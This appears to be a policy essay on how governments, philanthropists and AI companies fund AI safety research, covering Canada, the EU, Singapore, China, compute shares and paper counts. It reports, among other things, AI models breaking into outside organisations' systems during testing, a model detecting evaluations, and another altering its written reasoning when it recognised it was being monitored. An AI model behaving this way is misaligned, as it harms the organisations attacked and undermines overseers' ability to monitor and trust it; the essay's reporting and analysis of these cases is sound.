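The Canadian government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 with C$50 million (roughly US$36 million) over five years. It is separate from the American centre with the same initials. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. In one, researchers propose their own projects to CIFAR, the research organisation that also funds four projects in Britain's Alignment Project. In the other, the government chooses the subjects and works with the National Research Council. When officials wrote the note, that second stream had 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of AI agents.

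CIFAR's programme has C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). It began with ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). An AI Forge project can cost about twenty times as much. Topics include a tool to detect foreign interference and ways to stop models memorising private information (infonews.ca, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). Yoshua Bengio leads an interpretability project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions.

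CIFAR also funds longer projects, with up to C$700,000 each over two or three years, according to The Logic. The first two deal with AI-generated evidence in court and with models that handle some dialects worse than others. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the programme's 2025 spending at C$2.4 million for 12 projects, which is what ten small grants and two C$700,000 grants would cost. In March 2026 CIFAR added eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, worth just over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

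Few of these projects would fit DARPA's list. Lowey reports that the programme would at first study known and emerging risks, not the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival. Canada thus kept the social questions that Britain removed from its own institute's work. A decent economic argument supports this choice, since a fake recording in court causes problems for the judge and the other party, but hardly any for the company whose model made it.

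In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Canada's share is three times the institute's original five-year budget. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing capacity in Canada.

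Ministers justified this on grounds of both safety and national independence. In LawZero's (2026) announcement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and said the project would strengthen technological sovereignty. His Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, stressed "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero's complaint differs from DARPA's. If LawZero is right, companies are building the wrong kind of system, and more research on making that system safe won't be enough.

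I think the bet is defensible but very concentrated. Nobody has shown that a system without goals of its own can match today's agents, and C$300 million would pay for 3,000 of CIFAR's small grants. LawZero expects Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for other companies' models before it replaces anything, which would require those companies to install it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero became a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressures. Government funding may now make government pressure harder to resist.

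Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer*. In December, Solomon gave it C$2 million for cyber defence research, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on federal systems. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

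The government is planning to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer with which the institute has an agreement on safety research and testing. If it does, a poor test result could reduce the value of the government's shares. The institute advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with a model's developer, and it should follow that advice whenever it publishes anything about Cohere.

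### The European Union

The EU relies more on rules. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks at their own expense. Economists usually recommend this approach when a company's activity can harm outsiders, but it requires a regulator that can tell whether the company has done the work properly. The European Commission's AI Office has had to buy much of the expertise needed to judge this.

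Its main purchase is a set of contracts worth €9.08 million, about as much as the American testing centre gets in a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the legal basis is three articles of the Act, which cover monitoring developers, evaluating their models and requiring them to make changes. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the weapons and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyber lot at €2 million.

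For each danger, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office and describes how the harm could occur. It then proposes thresholds and develops new tests. A consortium led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot. The consortium will also assess frontier models for the AI Office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio, already had a contract from CAISI to develop biological tests (SecureBio, 2026), so the US government and the EU depend on some of the same few experts.

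A regulator needs evidence that will hold up if a company's lawyers challenge it. Suppose the AI Office requires stronger safeguards for any model that correctly answers more than 80% of a certain kind of question about making pathogens, and a model answers 83 out of 100 correctly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* uses the same score as an example and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval includes 80%, so the developer can argue that the model's true rate is below the threshold and that it scored higher by chance. If the model answers 830 out of 1,000 correctly, the interval narrows to about 80.5% to 85%, and that argument becomes much weaker.

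The AI Office therefore has reason to pay for large sets of questions, but it must keep them from developers. A company that had the questions could train its model to fail them or to refuse only those questions, so the Commission specifies that the new tests will be "private to the Commission".

Arrow's case for public research doesn't apply to secret tests, because they lose their value if too many people see them. The AI Office is buying these tests for the state's own use. Its contracts are unlikely to produce much research on why a model is dangerous, since a regulator can act on a clear result without knowing the cause.

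The method also works better for pathogens than for loss of control, because biologists know roughly what making a pathogen involves and can write questions about each step. People who study loss of control have much less evidence to draw on, mainly laboratory experiments and incidents such as those of summer 2026. Universities and companies can also apply for grants on trustworthy AI under Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, which is better suited to slow and uncertain work.

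### Singapore

Singapore's best-known contribution is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a document produced after its government invited AI researchers in April 2025 to agree on which safety problems most needed work. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The new edition adds the resilience of society, because misuse has grown and prevention has often failed.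 Governments might, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still can't buy the materials.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are three to 12 months behind the best closed models. With a little extra training, a user can often make such a model stop refusing dangerous requests. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never had, so the Consensus recommends research on filtering weapons-related material out of training data. It also calls for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and for tests of whether someone can easily restore it.

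Another priority is finding ways to test models that can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that a Claude model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results could not be reliable evidence of its alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so researchers need ways to check the supervising systems. Both problems are on DARPA's list in some form, but neither has much to do with any one country's armed forces.

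The Consensus states that investment in AI capabilities "continue[s] to outpace safety efforts" and calls for more public and private money. As with DARPA's workshop, the agreement is good evidence that the problems are real but weaker evidence about which should take priority, because a long list can include every participant's preferred topic.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the case for relying on research grants. If a company already has a suitable safeguard but doesn't use it, a government won't solve the problem by paying a university to invent a better one.

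The Singapore AI Safety Institute does more practical work, much of it on languages and everyday uses that American companies have less reason to study. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes how participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. This is a fairly convincing example of safety testing that the market fails to provide, because a developer may earn too little from a language with few speakers to test its product thoroughly in that language.

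### China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, has a programme whose name NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) translates as "Interpretable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods". The case for it begins much like the American one, with the complaint in NSFC's guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), that deep learning is fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on data. NSFC wants researchers to combine rules with learning, as DARPA does in CLARA.

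Most of the 11 topics NSFC lists for 2026 apply AI to science, medicine or engineering. One team is to speed up the design of stellarators, a type of fusion reactor. Another is to build a model that helps engineers design aircraft and rocket engines, and to produce at least three working prototypes with different levels of thrust. A pathology project needs data from at least 500,000 patients.

The topic closest to interpretability concerns what happens inside neural networks during training. Researchers must explain why larger models improve in such a regular way, why the error sometimes jumps, and what makes a network prefer memorising to reasoning. They must check their explanations on models with at least a billion parameters, then use the theory to design a new kind of network that outperforms the standard one. A DARPA manager might want the same theory to predict a failure, whereas NSFC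 wants it to guide the training of better models. NSFC describes the programme's purpose as supporting China's leading position in international technological competition.

NSFC plans to fund about five projects at 2 million yuan each and about four at 3 million to 5 million yuan, all for three years. The total is small, at 22 million to 30 million yuan, or about $3 million to $4 million, which would pay for two or three AI Forge projects. The 2022 edition of NSFC's guide offered more, between 34 million and 44 million yuan calculated the same way, with most of the awards going to small exploratory projects. NSFC may simply be moving from many early ideas to a few large applications. These figures cover only direct costs, and the dollar conversion understates how much of a researcher's time the money buys in China.

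China also has a much broader national project on AI. The project office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) is a guide to its first "public" projects of the year. The project's listed aims include world leadership in AI, wider use in the economy and national defence, and a fairly complete system of AI law and ethics. The first task described in the guide is to develop AI agents that can form scientific hypotheses and plan experiments. The word "public" suggests that there are other projects the office doesn't advertise.

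Chinese officials often say that AI should be "secure and controllable", though NSFC doesn't use the phrase in its 2026 guide. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", so they don't have to choose between the terms as their British and American counterparts did. "Controllable" can mean either that people can keep a system within bounds or that China can run it without depending on foreign suppliers. A grant for "secure and controllable" AI might therefore pay for something very like AI Forge, or for a domestic replacement for an American chip.

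This makes it impossible to work out from grant guides what China spends on safety research. The guides leave out any research the armed forces fund and the core budgets of state-backed institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose Zhou Bowen sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Counting every project with "interpretable" in its title would include work on fusion reactors and rocket engines, while counting only those with "safety" in the title would miss useful theory.

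### The international network of institutes

China isn't a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main group of government AI institutes. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to its mission statement (2024), the network aims to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

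A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) groups it with the earlier name changes. The new name more accurately describes what the members do together, which is mostly testing. Under it they also commit to less, since an institute can measure a danger without recommending any action.

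Members published results from early joint tests at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Britain have led tests of models in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore and South Korea later gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data. Some agents finished a task correctly but mishandled the data along the way, which a tester who checked only the finished work would have missed.

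Such comparisons are difficult because when two institutes get different results from the same model, the cause may be the questions, the model's settings or the scoring method. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first common guidance, which covers settings, scoring and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

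The programmes share methods more readily than results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness in general, but advises evaluators to withhold three things: questions and answers that would help somebody build a weapon or attack a network, details of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and a large part of any test set, so that it stays out of training data.

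How much institutes should withhold depends on the recipient. The developer of the chatbot that gave British testers an anthrax recipe needed to know exactly how they had got it. Under the Canadian advice, other governments' institutes might learn the method through a secure channel, while the public would get only a general description. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that institutes should keep monitoring the factors behind such decisions, because those factors change.

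Keeping test questions secret makes it hard even for allies to explain conflicting results. If a model exceeds a threshold on the AI Office's private test but not on a British one, neither side can find out why unless one shows the other its questions. Sharing them makes a leak more likely, and the AI Office may need the same questions for its next case against a developer.

Sharing with China is harder still, but the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, identifies "areas of mutual interest" in which rivals lose little by cooperating. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. The areas include some risk thresholds, evaluations and methods of verification. For example, agreeing on what counts as an unacceptable cyber capability doesn't help anyone build a better model.

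Interpretability fits the comparison less well because, as NSFC's programme shows, a theory that explains why a network fails can also help engineers train a more capable one. A government that sees AI as a race therefore has a reason not to share it. Bengio and colleagues also want research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove that they are keeping a promise without revealing their secrets, though both sides would first have to trust the hardware.

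## How large the gap is and whether companies are closing it

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend $1.5 million, the most a first-cycle AI Forge project could cost, about every 65 seconds, and the programme's entire $40 million in about half an hour.

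The large difference between the two sums is poor evidence of neglect. Capital spending pays mostly for data centres and chips, which will serve customers for years, and little of it is research. The total excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing, while the AI Forge figure excludes computing. There is also no reason the two sums should be similar. A country spends far more on building bridges than on studying why they collapse, and may still be spending enough on both.

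A better comparison would use companies' spending on safety research, but frontier developers do not publish those budgets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues complain that companies hold much of the best information about AI research and disclose it only when they choose to.

By Nelson's argument, a gap exists if companies turn down projects that would be worth their cost to society. Even complete accounts would not show whether they do, because a company could spend 30% of its research budget on safety and still turn down many such projects, or spend 3% and turn down none.

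### Shares of computing power

Anthropic has published the most useful figure so far. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself, so Anthropic has already automated some of its safety research.

The company calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If such work took another 10% of the computing, and half of that counted as safety, the 6% would become 11%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on machines. The figures also cover only a single week, which the company chose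 and measured itself, and that week may not be typical.

The figure still gives a sense of scale. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on research computing and gave 6% of it to safety would spend $60 million on safety, 50% more than the Pentagon has announced for AI Forge. Anthropic does not publish its total, but it probably spends well over $1 billion. The gap is therefore not a matter of companies spending less on safety than governments do.

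OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing from training towards safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. That figure doesn't include the computing OpenAI already used for safety. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. But a company that monitors its own agents is taking a precaution, and may learn little that helps anyone else.

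Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also want outsiders to audit the figures. Each company would log every job and the chip hours it used, and classify each job as capability research or other work. They argue that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a cut in capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, the change in their example, but it would be too crude to check a safety share of 6%.

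### Papers and people

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all of the nearly 56,000 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It uses a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
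| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The claim that academics neglect the subject was fair in 2022, but it is much harder to defend now that one in twelve accepted papers is about it.

The totals by subject do not fit well with the case for AI Forge. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers over the eight years, and adversarial robustness is third, with 298. Control has nine, but DARPA defines control more broadly, and some of the work it wants would be counted under other subjects, such as alignment training (457 papers) or monitoring (53). Many control researchers also publish in reports and blog posts, which the count excludes.

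Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, which together make up at most a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible link to a safety organisation or a specialist funder. Universities therefore seem to have plenty of people willing to do this work. This supports the part of Marge's case for AI Forge about computing and access to models, and weakens the idea that professors need a grant to become interested.

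Other counts give very different results. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, used a deliberately broad definition and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. At the three conferences, the share from 2019 to 2023 was just under 1%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only papers on generative AI and included work on reliability. It counted 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439, or 12%.

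Counting each company's publications is even less reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classifies blog posts and papers by title, and finds the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But it counts a product announcement as much as a year's research, so Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because it had more products to announce.

Headcounts are rough too. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, but that figure covers mainly organisations known for such work and leaves out many university researchers. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, though many of them will secure computers or build monitoring systems rather than do research.

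### What companies pay outsiders to do

Companies spend less on research when the results will be shared with everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. According to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund has had just over $10 million since late 2023, some of it from philanthropists. The 11 grantees in its second group shared a little over $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals, on subjects such as biological risks, cyber-attacks and the detection of scheming by AI agents.

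The non-profit that managed the fund closed in 2025. The Forum took over the fund and said it would spend what was left on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles, but it did not announce new money.

This is roughly what Nelson and Arrow would predict. Each of the four companies can afford to fill such a fund many times over, but each would pay the whole cost of its contribution and share the benefit with three rivals. They do have some interest in shared work, since they publish some of their own safety research, and OpenAI later gave £5.6 million to Britain's £27 million Alignment Project. But the fund is the clearest case where they agreed that something was worth doing together, and in its first years it raised about a quarter of AI Forge's budget.

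Philanthropists fill part of the gap. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks for proposals on rare failures, models that detect when they are being tested, harm that appears only after many steps, and groups of agents that collude. All of these topics overlap with DARPA's list, and none is specific to the military.

Private investors have also funded companies that promise safety. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, 200 times AI Forge's budget. The company has said its only product will be a safe superintelligence. However, that money funds building the superintelligence as well as making it safe, and nobody outside the company knows how it is split between the two.

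### The incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence about the gap is a series of accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August. On 18 September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

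These developers had safety teams, published research and sold their products partly on trust, but their precautions were clearly insufficient. Anthropic's case also shows how easily a team can miss rare failures. If each of the three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs, and a team that examined 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of seeing a break-in.

But it isn't clear that the companies lacked research. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing. Chen said that OpenAI's incidents involved a few models under the same flawed testing procedures, which the company has since dropped. If these explanations are right, the companies needed to take more care with methods they already had, and a grant to a university would not have helped much. The Singapore Consensus also says that many recent incidents called for more care with existing methods.

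The accidents led OpenAI to pause some of its frontier training in August, while Anthropic saw no need to do the same. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules the company has adopted since. It now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI admits that the new requirements slow its releases.

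Anthropic followed on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public.

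All this is good evidence that companies respond to failures, but it is less clear that they act on dangers before something goes wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years there. He argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, whereas nuclear engineers and airlines plan for failures they have not yet had. Anthropic's delay is a partial exception. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, but he made the decision after four months of bad publicity for the whole industry.

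The incentive also depends on people finding out about accidents, because a company that can keep one quiet has less reason to prevent the next. Google disclosed its break-ins four months later, after a newspaper asked about them. The Australian government says that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health system.

### Which of DARPA's challenges would a company pay to solve?

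DARPA says its fifteen challenges lack "immediate commercial payoff", a claim that can be checked for each challenge separately. The table gives a judgement of whether a company has a reason to do the work. It does not cover whether companies will do enough of it.

| Commercial reason | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Strong | Understanding agents; checking AI's scientific results; steerability; containment; intervening while an agent is running; poisoned training data; attackers who adapt |
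| Doubtful | Causal interpretability; tracing late failures; automated explanation; provenance; predictive evaluation; groups of agents |
| Weak | Continual learning under attack; common measures of robustness |

Seven of the fifteen items on the list DARPA published in June seem to be things customers want. A business will not give an agent its bank details if the agent ignores instructions or obeys whoever sends it a deceptive email. Developers that sell AI to scientists need to know whether its discoveries are real. The commercial case for containment may have looked doubtful in June, but after July every frontier developer had to see it as its own problem. The armed forces will still have special needs, such as keeping classified and unclassified files apart, but they can build on what companies make.

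The doubtful cases differ from one another. Causal interpretability might pay off handsomely, but slowly, and rivals could use the results.

With late failures, the customer would pay to know why an agent overspent, but the developer may not want to supply a tool that proves its model was at fault. The same conflict arises with provenance, where a buyer wants a complete record of what went into a model, but the developer may regard its training data as a trade secret or fear a copyright suit.

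Automated explanations will sell whether or not they are accurate, because most buyers can't tell when an explanation is well written but wrong. The market may therefore produce plenty of explanations and too few ways to check them.

Developers have a commercial reason to do some predictive evaluation, since they all want to know how often their products will fail in ordinary use. That incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $500 million a year. A company worth $20 billion would go bankrupt before paying for all of it, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year, and it would refuse to spend $100 million a year to remove the risk. A company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was in late November, could in principle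 pay the full $500 billion, so it would have good reason to spend the $100 million if it expected a court to hold it liable.

When agents from several companies interact, there may be nobody to hold liable. Each agent might behave acceptably on its own, and each developer could blame the others.

Only two challenges have weak commercial backing. Continual learning under attack matters most to military units in combat, and a developer gains little by funding a common measure of robustness that might rank it below a competitor.

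DARPA's claim holds for only some of the items on its list. If the aim is to fund what companies won't, the money should go first to the work in the bottom two rows of the table. The second list of challenges departs from that priority in one respect, because it drops the separate headings for provenance and common benchmarks.

### A proposal that resembled AI Forge

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, published a more careful version of the argument a year before DARPA's list. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) accepted that companies will fix the failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash. He expected them to neglect three other problems: understanding the unexpected abilities of larger models, protecting AI infrastructure from hostile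 states, and preventing harm from many agents acting together.

His main remedy was a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would supply models and computing credits, and get early access to the results and a share in the intellectual property. The White House AI plan, which called for a DARPA-led programme, appeared six weeks after his memo. AI Forge looks much like the consortium he proposed, whether or not officials had read the memo.

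The government did not adopt all of Kraprayoon's proposals. He also wanted a fellowship for young researchers, at about $40 million a year including grants. Some fellows would do research, with time at government laboratories. Others would spend a fixed term awarding small, fast grants, and the best of them could later run larger programmes at DARPA or NSF. For work with clear milestones, such as a secure computing cluster, he suggested advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone builds it. If Congress provided no new money, agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security. OpenAI later said it had moved the same share of its computing.

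His three predictions have had mixed results. The July attack involved a swarm of agents, so he was right to worry about them. But Anthropic is now spending heavily to protect its models from theft, without waiting for a federal programme. Researchers have since done a great deal of work on the abilities of larger models, though nobody can say whether it is enough.

Kraprayoon also writes in the memo that companies would cooperate because they need security solutions to win customers in regulated industries. If so, they have a commercial reason to pay for at least some of the research themselves, which is in tension with the case for government funding. AI Forge has inherited this problem. A subsidy might still make the research happen sooner or make the results public, but the government should then ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to models.

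### "The market will not do it"

The best argument for this view is that whichever company slows down first loses business to its competitors, which can be true even if no developer is careless. Suppose two developers could each delay a model to do more safety work, and the work would save each of them $2 billion in later accidents. A company that delays alone loses $3 billion of business to its rival, more than the work would save it.

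| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | Both gain $2 billion | Company loses $1 billion, rival gains $3 billion |
| **Company does not delay** | Company gains $3 billion, rival loses $1 billion | Neither gains |

Each company earns more by not delaying, whatever its rival does, so neither delays, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed to delay.

Industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. His own company, however, is one of those setting the pace. The leading companies also face cheaper rivals. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, from Tom's Hardware,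 cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

Anthropic delayed anyway, although under the simple model it should not have. OpenAI was also holding back an AI model, so Anthropic was perhaps in the left-hand column of the table, but even there it could have gained by racing ahead. Customers, employees and regulators evidently impose penalties that the simple model leaves out. Amodei does not seem to think these are sufficient, because he called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" in the same essay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic in the Tom's Hardware article, thinks that many of the companies' fears are genuine, but that safety rules would also protect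 them from cheaper competitors.

This argument supports rules more than research grants. If two companies are racing because each would lose money by stopping, paying a professor to study interpretability doesn't change that. The grant helps only if the research makes safety cheaper.

### "Reliability sells"

The opposite view is that companies will do the work because customers demand it and don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, the share of outcomes in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. No public programme has achieved anything similar. The incentive should grow as AI does more valuable work, because customers will have more to lose.

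The same model also shows the limits of this incentive. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Astra sometimes recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations. OpenAI says that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so this is a warning sign rather than a disaster. But customers notice whether an agent does what they asked, and few will ever check whether its reasoning is easy to monitor. A company that listens to its customers will therefore probably improve how well its agents carry out requests faster than it makes their reasoning easier to monitor.

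OpenAI itself discovered and published the problem, and before deploying its models it now evaluates how easily they can be monitored. So a company can care about things its customers don't see, but it is unclear how long that will last when a less scrupulous rival is ahead.

### "Safety research makes models more capable"

Some safety research improves commercial products. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it made the chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Interpretability research that explains why a model makes mistakes can also help developers build a better one.

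If this is generally true, public funding is in trouble from two directions. Companies already have a reason to do the work, so a grant may only save them money. And the grant could shorten the time available for making AI safe. Suppose researchers gain 20 units of safety knowledge a year. A project that adds 10 units but brings dangerous models forward by a year has cost them 20 to gain 10. In general, a project that adds *g* units and brings the danger forward by *t* years helps only if

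*g* > *rt*,

where *r* is the number of units that researchers gain in a year. Here the project breaks even if it brings the danger forward by six months.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing computing to safety early, before anyone knows how well the research will work, has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. Gan also finds that the developer could get most of the benefit by initially giving customers less computing, without slowing its capability research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The starting risks are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of computing improves safety, so the direction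 of these results is more reliable than the percentages.

The objection is serious only for some subjects. A theory of how networks learn could speed up capability gains considerably, which is why China's science foundation pays for one. A better sandbox, a record of where a model's parts came from or a common test of robustness would do little to make the next model more capable. Companies also have less reason to fund such records and common tests, so an agency could avoid the problem without giving up much.

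### "Security money goes to the army"

Other critics accept that governments should fund safety research but object to what they fund. DARPA wants decision-makers to "deploy advanced AI with justified confidence", so its programme succeeds when the armed forces use more AI, which may not make anyone safer. If research cuts an agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and commanders then use it on 30,000 missions instead of 10,000, the number of failures rises from 100 to 150.

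The harms most people are likely to face get less attention. AI Forge has no challenge on biased loan decisions, fraud or chatbots that give bad medical advice. Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. Strauss and colleagues see gaps in research on the everyday use of AI, and an army has no particular reason to fill them.

The critics are right about the aims but may overstate the effect on the science. The close match between DARPA's list and Schmidt Sciences' shows that most of these problems arise in hospitals and banks as well as in armies, and AI Forge prefers its teams to release their software publicly. Public harm and national security also overlap, as they did when agents got into Australia's health system.

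It is also uncertain whether the money would otherwise have gone to research on public harms. NSF's civilian programme on safe AI closed to new proposals in January 2024, more than two years before AI Forge began, so AI Forge did not displace it. The first projects will provide a better test when they finish, because a team that has learned to trace an agent's late failures could then try the method on either a missile-defence simulation or a hospital's appointment system. It will probably choose whichever its funder asks for.
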